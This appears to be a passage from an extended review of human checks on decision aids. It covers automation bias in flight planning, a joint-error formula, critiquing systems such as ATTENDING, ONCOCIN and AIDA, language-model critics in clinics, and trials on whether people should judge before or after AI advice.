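*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues), a NASA report on the experiment, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. This claim is too strong, because it compares four pilots out of ten with one out of ten, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small counts, gives a probability of about 0.30 for a difference at least this large if the two versions had the same effect. Combining the constraints and automatic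 groups, which makes the comparison 7 in 20 against 1 in 10, still gives a probability of about 0.21. The result for the automatic group alone is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

There is better evidence that the program's design changed how the pilots worked. The groups differed significantly in the routes they chose in the first two problems, and in how many pilots explored more than one class of route in the first and third. In the fourth problem, the computer again suggested a reasonable route. Seven pilots in the automatic group followed it, and five in each of the other groups chose a similar one, but the difference was not significant.

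But only the third problem had a poor recommendation, so the claim that a suggestion leads pilots into a poor route depends on the choices of eight people. What they said as they chose makes the explanation believable, but it can't show how often the same thing would happen with other weather or another program. Having to think aloud may also have made the pilots more deliberate than they would be in a cockpit.

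Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. The 1997 paper drew on both the dispatchers and the pilots, and concluded that a recommendation can have a significant effect when it appears early in a person's own evaluation of a problem, because it changes how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision.

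The dispatchers showed the effect too, so it is less likely to be limited to pilots. But they used the same program on the same problems, so their results are little evidence of how people respond to other kinds of poor recommendation. The finding about early advice is consistent with anchoring.

Smith and colleagues also trace brittleness to causes other than unforeseen situations. Designers may wrongly predict how their system will behave, make mistakes in building it, or deliberately simplify the task to save money or time. Treating forecasts as certain looks like a deliberate simplification, and the researchers knew enough about it to choose a problem that would reveal it. Keeping a person in charge is supposed to protect against all of these weaknesses, including those nobody has found yet.

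### The arithmetic of a human check

The protection a human check provides depends on three rates: the share of cases in which the machine's recommendation is wrong (*p*), the share of those wrong recommendations that the operator accepts (*a*), and the share of right recommendations that the operator changes to wrong ones (*r*).

A decision can then go wrong in two ways. In a share *pa* of all cases, the machine is wrong and the operator accepts its advice. In a share (1 − *p*)*r*, the machine is right and the operator replaces its answer with a wrong one. Suppose for the moment that an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation always finds the right answer. The total is then

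joint error = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If a machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its operator accepts one in five of its wrong recommendations, the operator accepts a wrong recommendation in 2 per cent of all cases (0.10 × 0.2). If the operator also changes one in fifty right recommendations to wrong ones, that adds errors in another 1.8 per cent (0.90 × 0.02). The total error rate is 3.8 per cent, much lower than the machine's 10 per cent alone. The table compares this operator with two others who use the same machine.

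| Wrong advice accepted (*a*) | Right advice spoiled (*r*) | Joint error | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 60% | 2% | 7.8% | 10% |
| 60% | 6% | 11.4% | 10% |

The operator in the last row produces worse results than the machine would with nobody checking it. These rates are invented, but an acceptance rate of 60 per cent is plausible. Skitka's students followed about 65 per cent of their aid's wrong instructions, and four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted the eastern route.

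Spoiling 6 per cent of the right recommendations matters with this machine because nine in ten of its recommendations are right. One extra percentage point of *r* adds as much to the joint error as nine extra points of *a*. This limits what a general warning to be sceptical can achieve. If the warning lowers *a* by eight points but raises *r* by one, the joint error rises slightly.

Rearranging the formula shows that a check reduces errors only if *r* is smaller than *p*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*). For an operator who accepts 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations, this limit is about 4.4 per cent when the machine is wrong one time in ten, and about 0.4 per cent when it is wrong one time in a hundred. If the same operator also spoils 2 per cent of the right recommendations, the check would reduce errors with the first machine but raise the error rate with the second from 1 per cent to about 2.6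 per cent.

In practice the rates also affect one another, because people tend to monitor an aid less closely when it has been reliable. Suppose that engineers halve the machine's error rate to 5 per cent, but the first operator in the table begins to accept 60 per cent of its wrong recommendations instead of 20. The joint error then rises from 3.8 to 4.9 per cent, despite the better machine.

The assumption that the operator always corrects a rejected recommendation is optimistic. If the first operator in the table replaced half of the wrong recommendations he rejected with other wrong answers, the joint error would again be 7.8 per cent, the same as if he had accepted 60 per cent of all the wrong recommendations. A good replacement can be hard to find. Two of the pilots who had to sketch their own routes in the third problem each made six attempts before settling on one.

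The formula also needs an agreed standard of right and wrong, which is not always available. In the fourth flight-planning problem, a storm near Dallas lay in the path of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going north saved about three minutes and 2 per cent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting northeast. Ten of the 30 pilots preferred to go south, and Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. A pilot who overrode the computer in that case was not necessarily making the decision worse. Even with a clear standard, the formula counts every error equally, although eight extra minutes in the air is a much smaller loss than flying into a thunderstorm.

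In 1985 Woods described models in which an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person then decides whether it is correct. The pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how much evidence the monitor needed before raising an alert and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. In these models, an alert also seemed more useful as one piece of evidence than as a solution to accept or reject.

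### Technicians who worked for the machine

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians doing a job close to the filtering job that Woods had criticized. The technicians used an expert system to look for faults in an electromechanical device, and the system's design made them responsible for gathering the data it needed.

The program's design treated the technicians mainly as a source of data, but that role proved inadequate. Some situations were beyond the program's competence, and some of its instructions were too vague to follow without interpretation. When a step went wrong, someone had to recover from the mistake. All of this required the technicians to have substantial knowledge and participate actively.

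The study is relevant to the human check because the quality of a recommendation depends on its data. If a technician misunderstands what to measure, the program may reason correctly from a false reading and identify the wrong fault. Someone who has followed the diagnosis as it developed may notice that a reading makes no sense, but a technician who has only supplied the requested readings and then seen the conclusion has much less information with which to spot the error.

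Woods noticed that some designers cared more about getting people to accept a program's answers than about helping them judge those answers. One proposal was to let doctors enter any facts they considered important, even facts the program didn't use. The doctor in the drug case could then have entered the borrowed amoxicillin, and the ranking would have stayed the same. She might well have trusted the ranking more, because she would have reasonably but wrongly assumed that the program had used her information.

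Commercial interests could also weaken the human check. Woods had heard developers worry that a series of explanations might reveal enough about a program to help competitors build a similar one. Some makers of diagnostic systems were reluctant to provide good explanations because a technician who learned to diagnose faults well might leave and compete with the company. But a technician who never learns how the device fails is likely to accept more of the program's wrong diagnoses, and when he rejects one, he is less likely to find the real fault.

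## How a critiquing aid works

A critiquing aid needs both a description of the problem and the operator's proposed answer. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, treats the need for a proposed answer as the feature that distinguishes critiquing aids from other advisory programs. The program has to obtain the proposal, work out what the operator wants it to achieve, look for faults, decide which ones to mention and describe them.

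### From proposal to critique

A critic usually sits inside software that the operator already uses, so the operator doesn't have to enter the same data twice. A prescribing program, for example, already holds the patient's record, and the drug the doctor enters is the proposal to critique. Hagglund cites work that van der Lei completed in 1991, which showed that ordinary patient records held enough information for a program to generate useful critiques.

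A critic has more difficulty identifying the operator's proposal in a cockpit or a power-station control room, because the operator acts continuously and nothing marks where one problem ends and the next begins. Barry Silverman, an American engineer who built and studied critics, thought they would suit such places because they can monitor the operator and interrupt only when something goes wrong. But he acknowledged, in a passage that Irandoust quotes, that the critic would have to infer which actions belong to which problem.

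The program also needs information about the operator's goal, which the operator can enter or the program can try to infer. Without it, the program can comment only on features that every proposal of that type should have. For example, leaving pneumonia untreated is usually a mistake, but it may not be if the patient is dying and has asked only to be kept comfortable.

A critic has to leave out most of the trivial faults it finds. In the standard design, a component compares the operator's answer with the program's and passes on only the differences that exceed an acceptance threshold. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) describes this component as deciding whether a difference is worth bothering the user about. In the drug case, a program might rank doxycycline above clarithromycin because doxycycline costs a little less, and it could reasonably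 omit that difference. The risk of bleeding should exceed any sensible threshold.

The last step is to word the critique. In 1993 most programs assembled it from stock phrases, but Silverman and Wenig also wanted the program to explain each difference in the way that least disrupted the operator's own solution. For example, telling the doctor to order a blood test within days lets her keep her plan, while telling her to prescribe doxycycline replaces it.

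The right wording also depends on why the operator went wrong. Silverman and Wenig analysed this in terms of cues, meaning the facts and steps that a person might use in a task. They sorted them into four groups:

- *A*: irrelevant cues that the expert is attending to
- *B*: proper cues that the expert is attending to
- *C*: proper cues that the expert knows how to use but is neglecting
- *D*: proper cues that the expert does not know how to use

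The expert works from *A* + *B*, but a correct answer requires *B* + *C* + *D*. The critic supplies what is missing. A reminder is enough when the expert has neglected a familiar cue, but the critic has to explain an unknown one on the spot. The doctor in the drug case had forgotten about the warfarin, so seeing the patient's medication list would probably remind her. A newly qualified doctor who had read the list but never learned of the interaction would need to be told why the warfarin mattered.

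But both doctors would have proposed clarithromycin. A program that receives only the proposal can't tell which doctor made it, so it has to guess, ask, or keep a record of what each user knows. Silverman and Wenig accepted that no existing theory specified which correction suited which error. They also warned that experts often work by analogy with earlier cases and skip some of the proper cues without doing any worse. A skipped cue is therefore a reason to check a proposal more closely, but it doesn't prove it wrong.

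### Solving the problem or checking the answer

A differential critic solves the problem itself, compares its solution with the operator's and comments on the differences. An analytical critic checks the operator's solution against rules, requirements or a list of known errors, without producing a solution of its own.

Suppose a designer turns the recommending program from the drug case into a differential critic. The doctor proposes clarithromycin. The program works out its own answer, which is still amoxicillin because it has no record of the borrowed pills, and reports that she has departed from the preferred drug. The report is accurate, but she was right to avoid amoxicillin. An analytical critic would check clarithromycin against the patient's other drugs, find the rule about warfarin and report the interaction. It would not assess amoxicillin, because the doctor had not proposed it.

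The two kinds of critic would have differed even more on the flight planner's storm problem. A differential critic built on that planner would have raised no warning about the risky eastern route and would have flagged the turbulence on the safer western one, because the planner treated forecasts as certain. An analytical critic could have caught the danger with a single rule against flying through a narrow gap between severe storms, if someone had thought to write one.

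| | Differential critic | Analytical critic |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A full description of the problem and enough knowledge to solve it | Rules, requirements or known error patterns |
| What it can catch | Any large departure from its own answer, including mistakes nobody listed in advance | Faults that match a rule, even in a problem it cannot solve |
| What it misses | Mistakes that it shares with the operator | Faults that no rule covers |
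| Typical mistake | Objecting to a good answer because it is different | Objecting to a justified exception to a rule |

Differential critics have trouble when a problem has several good answers. Irandoust points out that when the two solutions differ fundamentally, the program can report that its own gets good results but can't explain what is wrong with the operator's. Such a critic may also lead people to make their work more like the program's. That does little harm in a training course, where the program presumably has more expertise than the student. In other settings, it could discourage original solutions or make people overconfident. Conforming to the program's solution also brings back some of the influence that a critic was supposed to avoid.

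Silverman listed four aspects of a proposal that analytical critics can examine: whether it is clear, coherent, workable and consistent with the facts. A prescription that gives no dose is unclear, and one that orders the same drug twice under two brand names is incoherent. Tablets won't work for a patient who can't swallow. A penicillin for someone with a recorded penicillin allergy conflicts with the facts. These checks don't require knowing the best treatment, so a prescription could pass all four and still treat the wrong disease.

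The two methods can be combined. Irandoust describes a medical critic by Rhein-Desel and Puppe that compares the user's diagnosis with one from a standard diagnostic program. It then separately checks that the user has met a minimum standard and made none of the obvious mistakes listed in a library. Human critics seem to combine the methods too. Sumner and colleagues observed that designers evaluating designs both checked features against criteria and compared one solution with another.

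### Useful without complete knowledge

Developers can start an analytical critic with a few rules, whereas they can't safely use a conventional expert system until its knowledge is reasonably complete. Irandoust gives the example of HYDRA, a kitchen-design system with only 24 critique rules, whose comments helped both amateur and expert designers in one study. The rules worked independently, so a developer could add or change one without affecting the rest.

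A critic can also begin work before the proposal is complete. *Design critiquing systems* (Robbins, 1998) distinguishes critics from tools that try to prove whether a design has a well-defined property. Proof often makes no sense for a half-finished design, so a critic errs on the side of caution and flags possible problems. Robbins's example is ArgoUML, a tool for drawing the structure of a computer program. When the designer adds a new component (a "class"), several critics point out that it still lacks a name and other parts. They withdraw these comments as the designer fills in the gaps. Another critic responds if two classes each inherit their features from the other, which is an error however the rest of the design turns out.

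Hagglund points out that a critiquing aid doesn't have to settle on one recommendation, so it can store several competing approaches to a problem and evaluate a proposal against each. Two hospitals might treat the same infection differently for good reasons, and the aid could tell a doctor that her plan follows one hospital's practice but not the other's.

A critiquing program may lack facts about the case, which is a separate problem from lacking rules. While planning a critic for general practitioners, Kuilboer and colleagues tested how much such facts mattered by having human reviewers play the part of the program. The reviewers commented on 87 patient visits using only the record, and they asked for more information 90 times. The doctors answered 64 per cent of these requests. According to Irandoust, the reviewers then left 74 per cent of their comments unchanged, revised the other 26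 per cent and added 15 new ones.

Kuilboer and colleagues took this as evidence that a critic could be useful without asking the doctor questions, which would interrupt the visit and make doctors more likely to reject the program. Yet a quarter of the comments is a lot to revise, and some of the revisions may have concerned important matters. The reviewers were also human and could fill gaps in a record from their own experience. Irandoust doubts that a program could do this as easily.

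Researchers disagree about where partial knowledge is enough for a critic. Rhein-Desel and Puppe suspected that critics had never achieved a breakthrough, despite broad acceptance of the idea, because criticising work in vague fields requires such complex knowledge. Irandoust answers that a critic can work in a vague field if people there solve problems by satisfying constraints. Kitchen design has no single right answer, but it has many requirements that a program can check separately, and fixing one fault usually improves the kitchen. In medical diagnosis, however, ruling out a few faults may not bring the doctor any closer to identifying the disease.

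How much work a critic takes to build also depends on whether it is differential or analytical. Hagglund thought a critic was typically harder to build than a conventional expert system for the same job, because it had to find a preferred solution and also respond sensibly to many others. That is true of a differential critic. An analytical critic with two dozen rules may take much less work, but its users have to remember how little it checks.

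### ATTENDING and ONCOCIN

Perry Miller's ATTENDING, which Irandoust describes as the first prototype critic, reviewed plans for anaesthesia. It organised the anaesthetist's plan as a hierarchy of goals, then used its own solution generator to evaluate each part from the top down.

An invented case shows how this method works. A man needs an emergency operation on his appendix an hour after a heavy meal. The anaesthetist proposes a general anaesthetic, starting with gas through a mask, then a breathing tube, then more of the same gas during the operation. A program using ATTENDING's method could deal with the plan as follows:

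1. It examines the choice of a general anaesthetic, considers a spinal injection as an alternative and finds the proposal reasonable.
2. It moves down to the way the anaesthetic begins. Gas through a mask works gradually, and a patient with a full stomach could vomit and inhale the contents before the tube is in place. The alternative is a fast-acting injection followed immediately by the tube. This carries a risk of its own, a drop in blood pressure, but a smaller one for this patient.
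3. It examines the gas for the rest of the operation and finds no objection.
4. It writes the critique: a general anaesthetic is reasonable, but because the patient has just eaten, an injection and immediate tube would be safer than a mask, as long as someone watches his blood pressure.

The critique accepts most of the plan and explains the drawbacks of the change. Irandoust classifies ATTENDING as a differential critic because it generated solutions for comparison. But it generated them within the structure of the anaesthetist's plan, which presumably made it less likely to criticise a plan merely for taking a different approach.

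The second step in this trace is what Miller called local risk analysis, in which the program weighs the risks and benefits of several acceptable choices. A simpler method, critiquing by reacting, looks up a ready-made comment for each wrong answer. It suits tasks that have only one or two right outcomes, a few objective rules and parts that the program can judge separately. When the parts affect one another, the program needs global plan analysis, which examines the plan as a whole. For example, three drugs might each lower a patient's blood pressure by a tolerable amount but together lower it dangerously.

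Miller came to think that a critic needed a narrower field than anaesthesia, and he later applied the method to treating high blood pressure. He considered critics most appropriate where a practitioner has to keep in mind many procedures, risks, benefits, side effects and costs. People easily forget some of these, and a computer can store them all.

ONCOCIN began as an expert system that produced its own cancer treatment plans. Langlotz and Shortliffe then developed a version that critiqued the doctor's plan. Robbins quotes their definition of a critique as an explanation of the significant differences between the program's plan and the user's. If a doctor proposed three-quarters of the usual dose of one drug and otherwise agreed with the program, ONCOCIN would need to explain only its choice of dose.

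ONCOCIN is a pure example of a differential critic. Robbins observes that it still emphasized the program's plan and used the doctor's only to choose which parts to explain. If the doctor had reduced the dose for a good reason that the program had no information about, the critique would still have given reasons for the full dose. She could at least compare those reasons with her own, which is easier than judging a complete plan from scratch.

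According to Robbins, the builders of ATTENDING and ONCOCIN both turned to critiquing to make expert systems more acceptable to doctors. Robbins wanted critiquing programs to support the user's own thinking rather than become a "more acceptable repackaging of expert system technology". Doctors might well prefer a program that lets them decide first, but that doesn't show they make fewer mistakes with it.

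### The Antibody Identification Assistant

An experiment in blood banking did measure mistakes. Red blood cells carry surface molecules called antigens, which differ from person to person. After a transfusion or pregnancy, someone may develop antibodies against antigens that their own cells lack, and donor blood carrying one of those antigens can then cause a dangerous reaction. A medical technologist therefore has to identify the patient's antibodies before a transfusion.

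The technologist mixes the patient's serum, the liquid part of the blood, with several samples of test cells whose antigens are known. If a sample doesn't react, the patient probably has no antibody to any antigen on those cells. In the invented panel below, a plus sign means the cells carry the antigen. A real panel covers many more antigens.

| Test cells | D | E | K | Fy(a) | Reaction with serum |
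|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | Yes |
| 2 | − | − | + | + | No |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | Yes |
| 4 | − | − | − | + | No |

The second sample carries K and Fy(a) but didn't react, so the technologist can cross out the antibodies to both. Anti-D and anti-E, the antibodies to D and E, each fit the results, because the two samples that reacted carry both antigens and the others carry neither. Suppose she notices anti-E first and reports it as the answer. The patient is Rh-negative, so his own cells lack D.

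The Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) left this reasoning to the technologist and monitored it for errors. Irandoust lists five checks. AIDA looked for the technologist's own errors of commission, such as crossing out an antibody without good grounds, and of omission, such as failing to cross out one that the results exclude. It also checked whether she had followed a complete protocol, whether her answer was consistent with the data, and whether it was plausible given how common each antibody is.

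In the invented case, her answer would pass the consistency check, because anti-E explains both reactions. The protocol check would flag that she hasn't ruled out anti-D, since AIDA required independent, converging evidence against every antibody that the technologist had not confirmed. The plausibility check would also flag her answer, because anti-E alone is very rare in an Rh-negative patient, which is one of the actual constraints that Irandoust mentions. She could then test cells that carry D but not E. The program can raise both objections without identifying the patient's antibody.

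*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared two groups of medical technologists working through four cases. The treatment group used the critic, and the control group had no decision support. Philip Smith had also worked on the flight-planning study.

The technologists with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often across the four cases (*p* < 0.000005). If the critic had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large fewer than five times in a million. This is much stronger statistical evidence than the flight-planning study offered about poor recommendations, though a *p*-value doesn't measure how many mistakes the critic prevented.

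The program was not fully competent to handle one of the four cases. Rules for this task can fail when, for example, an antibody is too weak to react visibly with cells that carry its antigen. The usual rule would then eliminate the right answer. Guerlain and colleagues found that people still tended to perform better with AIDA on that case, though the difference was too uncertain to count as established. They contrasted this with partly automated systems, where people usually have trouble recovering from the computer's faulty reasoning. In their view, people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, while the computer can still monitor theirs.

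The trend is encouraging, because an aid with deficient knowledge might easily have made matters worse. But the experiment can't show that critiquing is better than recommending, because the control group had no aid. AIDA gave the treatment group knowledge about antibodies, a strict procedure and a particular way of interacting with the computer. The knowledge and procedure alone could have produced the whole improvement in the cases AIDA's knowledge covered, and a program that just gave the right antibody might have done as well in those cases. To isolate the effect of critiquing, researchers would have to give another group the same knowledge as a recommendation.

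Irandoust describes another antibody study, in which Guerlain and colleagues compared a computer that critiqued the technologist's work with one that performed the task itself. Errors did not differ statistically between the two conditions when the computer's knowledge was adequate. In a case where its knowledge was brittle, misdiagnosis rates were 29 per cent higher for users of the automated version.

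This is more direct evidence for critiquing, and it fits the flight-planning results, in which the early suggestion did the most harm when it was poor. Irandoust thinks the critic's users stayed vigilant because they were still responsible for solving the problem. They would also have worked through the test results themselves, which gave them something to compare with the computer's reasoning.

This is still only one brittle case, and another might have gone differently. The practical benefit also depends on how often such cases occur. If 29 per cent means 29 percentage points, and one case in twenty is beyond the program's competence, critiquing would prevent between one and two misdiagnoses in every hundred cases. If it means a relative increase, the benefit would be smaller. A blood bank might reasonably want that protection, but it would have to weigh it against any extra time technologists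 spent on the other nineteen cases.

### When the critic is a language model

Somebody had to write down the rules for all these systems. Silverman and Wenig wrote that developers had to make a "prodigious effort" to apply critics even to limited fields. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text, removes most of this work. The developer writes instructions in ordinary language, perhaps with some guidelines, and the model can then comment on a proposal that nobody anticipated.

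One example from 2025 is AI Consult, which the Nairobi clinic operator Penda Health developed with OpenAI. As a clinician fills in the patient's electronic record, the software sends the notes, diagnosis and proposed treatment to OpenAI's GPT-4o model at set points in the visit. A green signal means the model has found no significant concern. Yellow marks a comment the clinician may choose to read. Red marks a more serious comment that the clinician has to view before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision.

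The system does the same work as an older critic, with the colours serving as the acceptance threshold, but a single language model now interprets the proposal, finds the faults, grades them and writes the comments. When ATTENDING's successors gave poor advice, a developer could in principle trace it to a missing rule, a threshold or a badly written phrase. With a language model, the developer can change the instructions and see whether the comments improve, but one change may affect comments on unrelated subjects, a problem that HYDRA's separate rules avoided.

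Because the model reads free text, it can use facts that no designer provided a field for. In the drug case, it can take the borrowed amoxicillin into account, but only if the doctor mentions it in her notes. It may also recognise her goal from the notes, so that it doesn't object when she withholds antibiotics from a dying patient who wants only comfort.

The distinction between differential and analytical critiquing is harder to apply to language models. When a model objects to clarithromycin, it may have identified a specific drug interaction, or it may have selected another drug first and then produced reasons against the doctor's choice. The doctor can't tell which from the comment alone. A developer can push the model towards analytical critiquing by asking it to identify the guideline that a plan breaks, or towards differential critiquing by asking it to write its own plan first and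 compare the two. Like earlier differential critics, a model given the second instruction may treat an acceptable alternative as a mistake.

The greatest change is in what happens when a proposal falls outside the critic's knowledge. A kitchen critic with 24 rules doesn't comment on anything those rules leave out. A language model can produce a fluent comment on almost any proposal, including one it is poorly equipped to assess, and some of the faults it reports may not exist. Hagglund expected a critic with limited knowledge to tell its user how reliable its comments were. Developers can build this into a rule-based critic because they know which rules they wrote, but nobody has a comparable list of what a language model can assess reliably.

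This also makes an experiment like AIDA's harder to design. Guerlain and colleagues could include a case they knew was beyond their program's competence and see whether people coped. Developers of a language-model critic have to search for such cases by testing the model on problems with known answers, and they may have to search again whenever they replace the model.

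## Critiques that come after the person has judged: trials and clinics

A critiquing aid needs a proposal to critique, so the person always judges first. Designers can impose the same order on other aids by hiding the recommendation until the doctor has entered her own answer. Researchers have tested what this changes, mostly by comparing people who see the machine's answer immediately with people who must first commit to their own. Two systems that comment after a clinician has judged are in use, one in German breast-cancer screening and the other in a chain of Kenyan clinics.

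### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose the doctor and the program from the earlier example, each wrong one time in ten with independent errors, answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. They will disagree in 18 per cent of cases, and a disagreement raises the chance that the doctor is wrong from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. When they agree, their answer is wrong only about 1.2 per cent of the time.

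Now suppose she sees the program's answer first and adopts it in 60 per cent of the cases where she would otherwise have reached a different one. Her error rate is still 10 per cent, because she gives up right answers as often as wrong ones. But she now disagrees with the program in only 7 per cent of cases, and nearly 7 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than before that an answer is right.

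This matters if somebody acts on the disagreements. If the doctor rechecks every disputed case and gets four in five of them right, her final error rate is 4.6 per cent when she judges first and 7.8 per cent when she sees the program's answer first. These figures are invented, and real errors are never fully independent. A blurred X-ray is hard for both the doctor and the program, and the program probably learned from images that other doctors labelled.

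Judging first also has drawbacks. Forming and recording an opinion takes time, and reopening a question that seemed settled takes more. People can also anchor on their own first answer, much as they do on a machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision tended to feel more regret, even though reversing led to better outcomes.

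### Steps that force people to think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom examine each of an AI's suggestions and instead act on a general view of how good the AI is. To interrupt this habit, the researchers borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine. This is a step built into a task that makes people stop and reason at the moment of decision, such as using a checklist or requiring a doctor to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis.

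The 199 participants, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, looked at pictures of meals. In each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI recommended a swap and gave reasons. In three of every 12 scored questions, the AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrate.

Some participants saw the recommendation at once, with or without a figure for the AI's confidence. Others had to go through one of three forcing steps: entering their own answer before seeing the AI's, waiting 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, or clicking a button if they wanted advice. Another version had no AI. Each person answered two blocks of questions, with a different design in each.

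| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled people's success on the questions the AI got wrong. But people still did much worse on those questions than they did without an AI, and they followed its mistake nearly half the time.

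Across all questions, the forcing steps did not significantly change accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. This implies that the forcing steps lowered accuracy by roughly 5 points on the questions where the AI was right, presumably because people rejected some good advice or never asked for it. The estimate is rough because the published averages include statistical adjustments.

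Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing steps, so a half-minute wait may work about as well as committing to an answer. The experiment is better evidence for slowing people down than for having them judge first.

Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex. The researchers also measured need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of completely correct swaps from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could easily be chance. Yet the people high in the trait were the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, so a company that chose its interface by asking them might well drop the version that helped them most.

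### Radiologists who read before or after the AI

Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison with specialists on a task close to their normal work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave a confidence score for each finding and added a red flag if the score reached 60 per cent. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw the output only after recording provisional answers, which they could then change.

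Comparing findings just below and just above the cut-off for a flag helps to show the AI's influence, because a finding rated at 59 per cent should look much like one rated at 61 per cent, but only the second is flagged. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings just below the cut-off and 48 per cent of those just above it. Among radiologists who judged first, the jump was smaller, from 25 to 40 per cent. The larger jump in the first group suggests that the flags anchored their judgements.

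Most of this effect came from non-critical findings. When the AI flagged one, radiologists agreed with the AI in 76 per cent of their answers if they saw the flag immediately, compared with 65 per cent if they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have looked harder for signs of a life-threatening condition, whatever the screen showed.

The radiologists who judged first hardly ever changed their minds, revising 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about one in twenty of those that conflicted with the AI. When they had reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they also wanted a colleague's second opinion less often, 9 per cent of the time compared with 22 per cent in the other group. The standard errors are large, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, people who ignore disagreements with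 the AI don't benefit from the information in them.

Overall accuracy was 91 per cent for the radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately, 90 per cent for those who judged first and 94 per cent for the AI alone. Only 7 per cent of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 per cent. A better comparison uses the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree. When the AI was right about these, the radiologists who saw its output immediately were more accurate than those who judged first (96 against 94 per cent). When it was wrong, they were less accurate (62 against 66 per cent). Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the groups had only eight and eleven people, so one unusual radiologist could shift the averages.

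Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first took no longer. But those who judged first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, while the others rated it 4.2. Some of those who judged first were irritated when the program prompted them to reconsider an X-ray they had already finished.

### A language model as first or second opinion

The radiologists' AI gave flags and percentages but no reasons. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to build a diagnostic assistant that also commented on the doctor's reasoning. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing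 which group had written them.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians had the model's analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered with the help of ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the program. The program acted as a differential critic. It returned its own analysis and a table comparing that analysis with the physician's answers, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physicians could then revise their answers. Those in the AI-first group could see a similar table if they wanted.

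The AI-first group scored 85 per cent on average and the AI-second group 82 per cent. After adjustment the difference was 3.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. Chance could explain this difference, and the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points or more. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient. That was one of several secondary comparisons, so other researchers should replicate it before clinics change how they work because of it.

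Everett and colleagues also report that physicians scored 75 per cent without AI, but this figure comes from the first answers of the AI-second group. No separate group worked without the model. The AI-second group's improvement from 75 to 82 per cent therefore includes any benefit of looking at the case again. The group's scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so some physicians replaced better answers with worse ones after consulting the model.

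These physicians were much more willing to revise than the radiologists had been. Even the 14 who had no further conversation with the model after receiving its analysis all changed something. Two features of the study may explain some of the difference: the model gave reasons, and the instructions required the physicians either to revise each answer or to keep it deliberately.

The model's analysis, however, was not independent of the physician's. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both together. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports how often all three diagnoses a physician had first listed also appeared in the model's supposedly separate analysis. This happened in 48 per cent of a sample of 29 cases from the AI-second group, compared with 3 per cent of 29 matching analyses from the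 AI-first group, where the model had not received the physician's answers.

A physician in the AI-second group could therefore take the model's agreement as confirmation when the model had partly copied her answers. Developers could probably prevent this by sending the model the case alone, saving its analysis, and only then giving it the physician's answers.

The order of advice measurably affected how much people relied on the machine, at least in the experiments with meals and X-rays. None of the three experiments found a significant difference in overall accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues report similarly mixed results from earlier work with non-specialists. Green and Chen found slightly better predictions when people judged first, while a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and two other colleagues found no difference.

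One likely reason is that the machine was more accurate than the people in all three experiments, so when they relied on it less, they also missed good advice. Judging first might improve accuracy more when the machine is less accurate, or when, as in the flight planner's storm problem, the person has important information that the machine lacks.

### The safety net in German breast screening

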